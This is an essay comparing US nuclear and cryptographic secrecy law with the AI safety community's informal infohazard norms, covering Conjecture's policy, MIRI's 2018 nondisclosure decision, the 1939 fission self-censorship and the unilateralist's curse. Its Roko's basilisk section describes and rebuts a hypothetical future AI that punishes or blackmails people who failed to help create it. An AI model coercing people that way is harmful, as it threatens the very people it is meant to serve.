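# How state secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography differs from AI safety's norms on dangerous ideas

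## State secrecy and the AI safety community's rules on dangerous ideas

State secrecy is the withholding of information by a government under rules that carry legal penalties. In the United States, two of the main technical fields it covers are nuclear weapons and cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, also withhold certain ideas. They work in companies, nonprofits and online forums, and their rules rest on custom, personal trust and sometimes employment contracts rather than criminal law. Members of this community still defend the rules by citing the secrecy around fission research and codes, but it is an open question how far that comparison holds.

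Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret, and anyone who discloses it without permission faces legal penalties. A clearance is official permission to see classified information, which an agency grants after investigating the person. Under the rule of need to know, even a cleared engineer may see only the secrets that their own work requires, and may be barred from asking about a colleague's work. Declassification is the formal release of information that was secret.

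Most government secrets become secret when an official marks them, but information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel is secret from its creation. It belongs to a separate legal category, Restricted Data, and stays secret unless the government declassifies it. Government cryptography mostly follows the ordinary rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, holds many of the secrets. Some university researchers who work on codes have sent their papers to the agency for review before publication.

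The AI safety community has what its members call infohazard norms rather than a state secrecy apparatus. These norms are expectations within a group that members will not share certain ideas, and custom, trust and reputation sustain them.

### Information hazards and idea hazards

The word "infohazard" is short for "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an example of such information. Bostrom's definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm.

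He then divided such hazards by the form the information takes. The pathogen's sequence is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specific details. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. This distinction matters for the comparison with states because a government can control copies of a blueprint much more easily than the spread of an idea that fits in one sentence.

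Bostrom described another type, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an already published idea raises the risk. An adversary must search among many possible ways to do harm, and publicly worrying about one of them shortens that search. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom's paper catalogues harms that information can cause. He declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information, and said that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to address those questions first. A researcher who cites the paper to name a danger therefore still needs a reason to think that a particular idea should stay hidden.

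Use of the word "infohazard" has also drifted within the AI safety community, where it can mean information that hurts the person who hears it or information that endangers everybody if it reaches the wrong hands. Bostrom's definition covers both senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of the community blog LessWrong, objected to the second use in July 2022, in a post listed in *Information Hazards*, the site's index of writing on the subject. Of the two best-documented cases of an infohazard norm being applied, one involves the first sense and the other the second.

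### Conjecture's policy

Most infohazard norms exist only in conversation, which makes them hard to study. An exception is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Conjecture published the policy on 29 July 2022 so that others could hold the company to account, adopt compatible rules and suggest better ones.

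The policy covers only information that would hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. It does not cover information that is merely embarrassing. Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume hazardous. Three are code, techniques and theories that let people train neural networks faster. The other two concern techniques already in print. Staff should not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used such a technique, or even that it is interested in one, because the news would draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

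Conjecture assigns every project one of three disclosure levels. Information about a "secret" project may go only to individuals on a written list. "Private" information may go to a looser group, such as the staff of Conjecture and of one other organisation. Anyone may hear about a "public" project. Conjecture applies the levels to whole projects and code repositories where it can, because it considers single ideas very hard to track. Staff share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, and the company adopted "need to know" as its default.

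At Conjecture, an "appointed infohazard coordinator" had access to everything. This was Connor Leahy, who led the company, with three named successors in order. Anyone could ask him to start a project as secret, and he had to justify a refusal. A new technical project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities was secret by default. A project could move from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. It could become public only if every member agreed again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Conjecture was still approaching candidates for the outside group, and gave Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples. One member's objection could therefore keep a project closed indefinitely. Conjecture planned to review the policy and the access lists every quarter, but it set no date on which a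 secret would lapse.

The lists are short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and people leak independently, then *n* people all keep them with probability *p*ⁿ. For thirty people, Conjecture gave the results as 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95%, and 4% when it is 90%. At 95%, a group of fourteen is already more likely than not to leak. Independence is a rough assumption, since colleagues share habits, including careless ones, but the overall trend is hard to dispute.

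Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job at once, including senior managers. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and must do so openly to the others who knew the secret. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next in line judges the case, possibly with outside help. Honest mistakes are treated leniently, particularly in the first months. Conjecture also asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements, so contract law backs part of the scheme. Between organisations, Conjecture wrote, mutual trust relied mostly on the threat that a leaker's name would be "forever tarnished". It thought this threat was sufficient because the field was small.

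Conjecture's policy has no equivalent of a clearance investigation. Conjecture wanted to avoid hiring people who have difficulty keeping secrets, but admitted that it could not reliably identify them or trust people's own predictions of how well they would keep secrets. It also said the policy was meant to prevent accidental leaks, and left protection against spies to later security work. A national weapons programme would have to guard against both.

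### Roko's basilisk

The other case is older and much better known. In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko posted an argument about a future AI. The fullest account is *Roko's basilisk*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong. Its admission that the ban on discussing the argument failed carries some weight because it comes from the side that imposed the ban.

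Roko started from Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's idealised wishes. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to have existed as early as possible, so it might commit itself to punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat could influence only people who foresaw it, so those who had thought the argument through would be most exposed. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. People came to call the argument a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading it was supposed to put the reader in danger.

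Most other users rejected Roko's argument. They pointed out that once the AI exists, punishing people for their past choices would use up resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, and said he was removing the post because it could give people nightmares and give a distant superintelligence a motive for blackmail. He deleted the post and the discussion beneath it, and imposed a ban on the topic that lasted several years. In one notice, quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, he told users that the original had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and asked them to stop discussing it.

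The ban made the argument famous. Within months an anonymous editor had added it to an article about LessWrong and said that the site's users believed it. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, published an entry on it, which remained the main source for several years because the people who knew what Roko had argued could not discuss it on their own forum. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many outsiders took the deletion as proof that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. According to the Alignment Forum, none of those reports cited any evidence of this beyond the moderation.

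Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to shout and had never thought Roko's version correct. He worried that somebody might repair one of the similar arguments. Since hearing such an argument could do a reader no good, he saw no reason to leave Roko's post up, however improbable the harm. He also explained why the basilisk fails: a blackmailer gains by making people believe the threat and then not carrying it out, and no human knows enough about a future AI to be a proper target. He said there were further obstacles but would not describe them in case his reasoning had a flaw.

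His rule is coherent if deletion has no downside. In this case the downsides were considerable, and Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression, published a year later, describes the mechanism fairly exactly. Generalising from the incident requires care, because the Alignment Forum entry calls it isolated and unusual, and nobody would have heard about a deletion that worked. And since the basilisk was a supposed danger to its readers, it offers little guidance on whether a company can keep a faster training method secret. It does show how such a norm operates when one person writes the rule, applies it and decides when it ends.

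### The charge of insularity

Under norms like these, outsiders are expected to accept that important work exists which they may not see. Conjecture's version goes slightly further, in that ideally nobody without a need to know would learn even how many secret projects there are. Staff should admit to the policy if asked directly, but an accompanying note advises them to steer the conversation to other work.

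A reader in that position cannot tell whether an argument is being withheld or does not exist. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint in October 2010, in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He was criticizing the institute where Yudkowsky worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which years later adopted a policy of not disclosing its research by default. Goertzel wrote that its supporters were telling whole research fields that success would kill everybody, and that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the claim. He did not accuse anyone of hiding an argument, and possibly nobody was. But once a community is known to withhold ideas, its members can answer any such complaint by saying they have reasons they cannot share,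 and the critic cannot test that answer.

Secrecy is only one reason the AI safety field is accused of insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose researchers, funders and friends overlap heavily in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and who often publish on their own forums. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. A research group could change all of this with some effort, but insularity is harder to fix when the group is withholding work it considers dangerous, because publishing that work would defeat the purpose of withholding it.

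Outsiders also have trouble knowing whether research was withheld because it was dangerous or because it would look bad. A single anonymous source, a former OpenAI employee, told Transformer that the company's reviewers closely read research papers before publication and mostly raised points about appearances, seldom about rigour. Conjecture explicitly distinguished dangerous information from bad publicity, but a reader who sees only that a paper never appeared cannot check which reason applied.

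Some of the sharpest criticism comes from insiders such as Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* she recalled that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion would bring it sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. Her most telling point is that the rules made it hard to discuss the rules themselves. Others at MIRI may remember the period differently.

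Secrecy within a group can also prevent internal criticism. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), Brennan reported on several troubled groups around the LessWrong community after interviewing ten people associated with them. At one, Leverage Research, teams kept their research secret even from each other, so the healthier teams could not act as a check on the others, some of which became paranoid about sabotage. The parallel with AI research is loose because Leverage worked largely on psychology, and Brennan blamed isolation and strange beliefs at least as much as secrecy.

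Defenders of the norms can fairly reply that anyone with a security clearance lives under stricter rules, and people seldom call a weapons laboratory a cult because of them. But an outsider can find out who has the authority to look inside the laboratory, what law binds them and where to challenge a refusal. The table compares the three systems on points like these. Its last column draws on Conjecture and LessWrong, and other groups may differ.

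| | US nuclear secrecy | US government cryptography | AI safety infohazard norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Atomic Energy Act | Executive orders, statutes | Custom, trust, some contracts |
| What is withheld | Weapon design, fuel production | Codes, code-breaking methods | Ideas that speed up AI or may harm readers |
| Who decides | Department of Energy, with Defense | NSA and other authorised officials | Coordinator, project members or moderator |
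| Penalty | Prison, up to life | Prison, loss of clearance | Dismissal, lost reputation, deleted posts |
| Appeal | Review on request, courts | Review on request, courts | Informal at best |
| Expiry | None automatic | Usually 25 years, with exemptions | None set |
| Outside checks | Congress, courts, inspectors general | Congress, courts, inspectors general | Trusted colleagues, if consulted |

People who have studied these differences take three positions. Defenders of the AI norms argue that physicists kept fission results out of journals in 1939 and 1940 before any law required it, and that AI researchers may justifiably do the same. Others argue that secrecy is legitimate only if it has a legal basis, a route of appeal and an end date. They conclude that a private community without these safeguards cannot justify secrecy the way a state can. A third group argues that state secrecy has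 itself worked badly, hiding errors and slowing useful research, and that AI safety should not copy it even if it could.

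## The case that the fission physicists of 1939 and 1940 set a valid precedent

Physicists began asking one another not to publish on fission in early 1939, seven years before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the Restricted Data category. Defenders of infohazard norms base their case on this order of events. If the physicists were right to hold back results without a statute, the lack of one cannot by itself make the AI norms wrong, even if the two situations differ in other respects.

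### Szilard's appeals and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He imagined an element whose nucleus, when hit by one neutron, would release two, which would hit further nuclei and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the participants' papers and on interviews, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They correctly thought his mechanism wouldn't work, suspected him of wanting money, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

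Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. A uranium nucleus hit by a neutron splits in two, and if the split frees enough new neutrons, a chain reaction can follow. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about that possibility. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi called the chance of a chain reaction remote, about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

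On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was most likely to be first to detect neutrons from fission. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

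The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the journal to wait. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

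At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, cabled Paris proposing that physicists send papers to journals as usual but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to hold off publishing. A rival group in Washington also agreed, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

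The French refused, for several reasons that Weart identified. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his collaborators thought a bomb was many years off, and feared losing both credit and research money if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. An American news service had made things worse by wrongly reporting that a Washington team had already announced the French result. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

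By then George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, had also given up on secrecy. Szilard later said that Pegram had relied on a mistake by Rabi, who had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia work and concluded that the news was out. Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

A defender can argue that this failed effort nearly succeeded. Within about three weeks, and without legal authority, the organisers had persuaded nearly everyone they needed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, credits his campaign with keeping many sensitive results out of print and says the campaign largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused. MIRI had commissioned the study to check whether the familiar story of Szilard's foresight was true and whether it held lessons for AI. It published the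 summary three years before adopting its own secrecy policy.

### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States carried on. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably be made to work. He also asked for help from the government's uranium committee, whose creation he and Albert Einstein had prompted. The only answer he got at its meeting on 27 April came from an admiral attending as an observer, who suggested that the scientists might get together and impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

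This exchange is probably the defenders' best evidence. Szilard had gone to the state first, and the state had left the job to the physicists. An AI researcher who has looked for a competent authority to take a dangerous idea to, and found none, is in much the same position.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and graphite, a form of carbon, seemed the only practical candidate. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied. Weart thought that publishing it might have changed the course of German reactor work, although *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes the usual account of the German error.

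In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper, "Atomic Energy from U238". He had worked out that neutrons in a reactor would turn the common form of uranium, by steps, into a new element that should also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, hinting at an official effort that did not yet exist, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

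Nobody had warned Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley. Their letter in the journal's 15 June issue reported the production of neptunium, the first step in Turner's sequence. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped settle the argument over secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile found a way to organise the censorship of fission research. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, and in June he argued for censorship at a meeting of its research council. The council set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of the part dealing with uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. His colleagues passed the manuscripts round by mail, released the harmless ones for publication and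 showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research.

No statute required anyone to take part in this prepublication review. As France was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. He now accepted it because he felt that physicists were "essentially on a war basis".

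### Credit for delayed work

A scientist who keeps a discovery quiet may lose the credit to someone else, so the organisers sought to protect authors' claims from the start. Under the plan of March 1939, authors would still submit their papers, so that the journal would have proof of who had been first. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

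Turner's case shows how the arrangement worked. He submitted his paper in the ordinary way, so the *Physical Review* had it on file from the spring of 1940, though Beebe's *A Selected Bibliography of Publications by, and about, Leo Szilard* (2025) lists it under 1946. He waited about six years for recognition but could still prove when he had the idea. Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group, which discovered plutonium at Berkeley, also submitted two letters to the journal, and that the details stayed out of print until after the war.

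Secrecy placed a heavier burden on junior physicists. Szilard persuaded Anderson, who was still a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also told the head of the uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made a name should be compensated for this sacrifice, and suggested extra pay from a special fund. An AI research group could protect priority more easily by publishing a digital fingerprint of a manuscript, a short code computed from the text that does not disclose its content, and producing the manuscript years later. Compensating junior researchers for lost publications would be harder, and they most need a public record of their work.

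### MIRI's decision of 2018

MIRI was the most prominent AI safety group to adopt secrecy as its normal practice. In November 2018, its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, who signed the post, gave five reasons for the policy.

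Soares's first reason was urgency. MIRI thought advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, and the recent pace of machine learning alarmed many of its staff. His second reason was that the work was of little use to outsiders at that stage. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and he compared its results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations. His third reason was that he expected researchers to progress faster if they did not have to write for wide audiences or justify their intuitions to them.

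The fourth reason was the danger that an insight into making AI safe might also show people how to make it more powerful. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which insights would. In his view, MIRI could safely publish anything like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds, because it makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of modern machine learning. Researchers who feared making a discovery that would make AI more powerful shied away from whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

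Soares's last reason was that the policy let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and work out later whether it was safe to release. He thought this was useful even when the fears turned out to be silly.

Only the last two reasons are much like Szilard's. The other three would apply equally well to a group working on something harmless, and Soares pointed to startup founders who work in "stealth mode" because it helps them concentrate. So the fission precedent can support only part of MIRI's policy. The evidence for the closed retreats also consists of the researchers' own accounts of their thinking.

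MIRI openly said it expected secrecy to make recruiting and judging new researchers harder, reduce useful criticism from outside, and leave donors unable to tell whether the work deserved support. MIRI would also do less to help other researchers, and keeping secrets would create social and administrative burdens. Soares called these drawbacks substantial in total but still expected research to go faster overall. He argued that waiting to share results would let MIRI choose later whom to tell, but conceded that it would also leave others less time to build on the results and make independent rediscovery more likely.

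### The unilateralist's curse

The most general argument for these norms applies to any field in which several people can each release the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member judges separately, and fallibly, whether publishing would do good, and can publish without the others' consent. The most optimistic member therefore decides whether the information is released, and the larger the group, the more likely that member is to be wrong.

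If an idea is in fact harmful and each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten researchers each have a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the idea comes out 65% of the time. With five researchers it comes out 41% of the time, and with twenty, 88%. For the group of ten to pose the same 10% risk as a single researcher, each member would have to cut their error rate to about 1%. Conjecture's calculation about leaks has the same form, with careless talk in place of honest misjudgement.

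Assuming that the researchers judge independently may overstate the risk. Researchers who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always agreed, the risk would fall back to 10%. Assuming that they have good motives, however, understates the risk. Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted to publish their own discoveries, which Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), called a clear conflict of interest.

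Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies. People can pool what they know before deciding, although this is awkward when the information is itself the hazard. They can discount their own optimism by estimating the idea's value given that everyone else has decided against releasing it. Or they can defer to the group while still disagreeing, as Fermi did in March 1939 when he agreed to go along with the majority. This third remedy needs no law. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused. Their agreement had no legal status either.

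The French decision fits the pattern fairly well. Laboratories in three countries were willing to wait, but one group thought the danger remote, and its decision settled the matter for everyone. The same arithmetic also counts against vetoes like those in Conjecture's policy. If ten members can each block publication, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project dangerous, the project stays unpublished about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recognised this as the same problem in reverse. A majority vote did well in their model because it guards against both wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding, while a rule of unanimous consent guards only against wrongly publishing.

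Bostrom and his co-authors also conceded that a rule of deference might have done more harm than good in the past, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the consensus of their day. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. They answered that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone happened to correct a worse bias towards deference. That answer is plausible but hard to test. The curse gives researchers a good reason to consult others before publishing something dangerous, but it does not establish how often they should keep quiet.

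### Four differences from AI research

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) rated Szilard's secrecy campaign a reasonably good match for AI safety work. In both cases, a few people acted early on a new kind of danger that most experts doubted, and they had little chance to learn from feedback. But the physicists had four advantages that AI researchers mostly lack.

The fission physicists could measure the effect they feared. A chain reaction depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, and Szilard, Fermi and Joliot-Curie could all run the experiment and compare answers. Defenders of the precedent reply that Szilard asked for silence before anybody had measured that number, when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. They can add that McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium without realising it, so a dangerous result may not look dangerous.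 Both replies are fair, but they work best for items like those on Conjecture's list, such as a technique for training neural networks faster, because a laboratory can measure the speedup. Nobody has proposed an equivalent of the neutron count for the conceptual work MIRI was doing, so two sensible people who disagree about its danger have no experiment to settle the question.

The physicists also knew whom they were hiding the results from. Germany was invading its neighbours, and it had excellent physicists. Ord lists this among the main differences from today, since the world is not on the brink of total war and the new technologies are not weapons. Defenders of the precedent can answer that the physicists were acting on fear, without proof of a German bomb effort. According to *Are you really in a race?*, they were wrong to believe they were in a race, because Germany decided against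 a project on the American scale. This makes AI researchers' uncertainty look less unusual, but it does little to support the precedent. The better answer is that an AI accident requires no enemy, only a developer who goes ahead too soon. But then there is no obvious friendly side to share results with, and the 1939 plan depended on sharing among allies.

Very few laboratories could do the work. The French experiment took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and Weart found that only the Columbia group was attempting anything similar at the time. Defenders of AI norms can say, as Conjecture did, that their own field was also small when the norms took shape. They can also say that silence is useful even if it gains only a few months. The events of 1939 are not very encouraging, because the organisers had only a handful of laboratories to persuade and still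 failed when one refused.

Finally, the physicists could work through journal editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so Breit could reach almost every author by writing to a few people. An AI researcher can post a paper online in an afternoon. Defenders of the precedent reply that editors had no legal power either, and that employers can take over their role, as Pegram did when he persuaded Fermi to withhold the graphite figure. This is a good reply for researchers at the same company, but an employer has no authority over anyone outside it. Breit's committee also drew its reviewers from several institutions, whereas MIRI's staff decided for themselves what to release.

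Formal secrecy soon replaced Breit's informal arrangement. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that individual restraint gave way to censorship by the journals, then to government secrecy under civilian scientists, and by 1943 to military secrecy under the Army. Those who set up the early stages thought the secrecy would be temporary. The physicists therefore set a precedent for scientists who act on trust in an emergency until a government takes over, but the AI researchers who cite it have no government ready to take over.

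## The case that secrecy needs law, appeal and an end date

Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, after the end of the war that had justified the physicists' improvised arrangements. This step matters most to people who hold the second position. They argue that citizens can accept secrets they will never see if public rules fix who may keep them, on what grounds and for how long, and if someone other than the keeper hears objections. They do not claim that officials choose their secrets well. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued more generally that a government may keep something secret only if it has justified doing so through a process that is not itself secret. The American rules roughly meet that test, since anyone can read them without learning the secrets they protect. Following two hypothetical secrets through the American system,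 and then an AI researcher's idea along the same route, shows how far an infohazard norm falls short of it.

### A nuclear secret

Suppose an engineer at a government laboratory finds a better way to carry out a critical step in enriching uranium. The Atomic Energy Act immediately makes her discovery Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), this initial secrecy is provisional and lasts until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on the discovery.

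The director starts from a list of information to presume secret and a list to presume open. The first includes details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. The second includes general descriptions of the same processes, along with mathematics, theoretical physics and the rest of basic science. The director must then weigh the risk that publication would help a foreign weapons programme or a terrorist against its possible benefits to public debate or the economy, and consider whether experts already know the discovery so well that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. So although nuclear information is born secret, on paper at least, someone has to justify keeping it secret.

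A trained classifier then marks the engineer's report with his own name and cites the written guide he relied on. Colleagues may read the report if they hold a clearance, have had training in the rules and need it for their work.

The rules encourage an engineer who thinks the secrecy unjustified to challenge it. Her agency has 60 days to answer and may not punish her for asking. If the answer does not satisfy her, or none has come after 180 days, she can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification, and then to the head of the larger office above it. These appeals are not very neutral, since the first may go to the official who classified the discovery and the second to that official's superior. People without a clearance can also propose that the department declassify something, without giving a reason.

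Her discovery has no set release date. The department must review its classification guides at least every five years and release whatever no longer meets the criteria, but a document containing Restricted Data never becomes public automatically. The secrecy continues even if a magazine publishes leaked details, and cleared staff may not confirm that they are accurate.

The rules also apply to people who have never worked for the government. If the engineer had made her discovery in her own garage, the department could still classify it, but the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary would have to make the decision personally and in writing. The department would then have to announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice could leave out every detail, but the public would still learn that the state had classified a private person's work, which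 is more than outsiders usually learn about a withheld idea in AI safety.

### A memo about a cipher

Suppose that in 2010 an NSA analyst wrote a memo about a weakness in one of the government's own ciphers. The memo would fall under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which covers most classified information outside the nuclear categories. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government.

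An official may classify the memo only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify, and the government must own or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, one of which includes cryptology. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. As under the nuclear rules, the official must not classify the memo if there is significant doubt, although Obama added that nobody can enforce this rule in court. Once classified, the memo must carry the official's name or identifier, a short reason and an instruction about when the secrecy ends.

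Access depends on clearance, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), a provision dating from October 1994, requires the President to set access procedures that bind every department.

The order also bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The nuclear rules contain the same ban and extend it to information that concerns only the environment or public and worker health. Anyone who misclassifies nuclear information, even through negligence, can face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to criminal penalties. Under the executive order, ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, and the agency can appeal only to the President. Officials still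 overclassify, but critics can cite the rules they broke.

A colleague who thinks the memo should be public can ask for review by an impartial official or panel, and can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of experts and senior officials. Only the President can overrule it. Members of the public can reach the same panel by requesting a declassification review and appealing a refusal. The panel is a better tribunal than the engineer has because it sits outside the agency that made the decision, but it is very slow. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. Under the new guidance, the panel will vote on whether to send such cases back to the agencies, and its staff will watch for further delay.

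The memo's secrecy at least has an end date. If the memo has permanent historical value, it becomes public on 31 December 2035, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. The NSA could claim an exemption, which the order allows for information whose release would impair American cryptologic systems. That would move the limit to 2060, or to 2085 in extraordinary cases. The agency would need the appeals panel's formal approval to keep the memo secret any longer. Only the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are automatically exempt from the 50-year limit.

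### An AI researcher's idea on the same route

An AI safety researcher in the engineer's place might work at a small nonprofit and have an idea that could make AI systems more capable.

She first needs to know whether the idea belongs to a category that her group withholds. Conjecture's staff have a written list, but a researcher elsewhere may have only a general sense that some things are too dangerous to share. The nuclear rules presume that mathematics is open, but when MIRI explained its secrecy in 2018, it gave probability theory as its example of knowledge that had made AI more powerful. A category that might have included probability theory has no obvious limit. Defenders can reply that idea hazards are by nature hard to delimit, and that a list of presumptions like the one in the nuclear rules would miss them. They may well be right, but then the researcher has to rely on somebody's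 judgement, and it matters a good deal who that person is.

In AI safety, a colleague or boss usually judges whether a researcher's idea is too dangerous to share. That person may also have written the rule and may control her salary. If she disagrees, she can argue, but nobody else has the job of hearing her appeal. Nobody faces a sanction for withholding too much either, whereas a negligent nuclear classifier does in principle.

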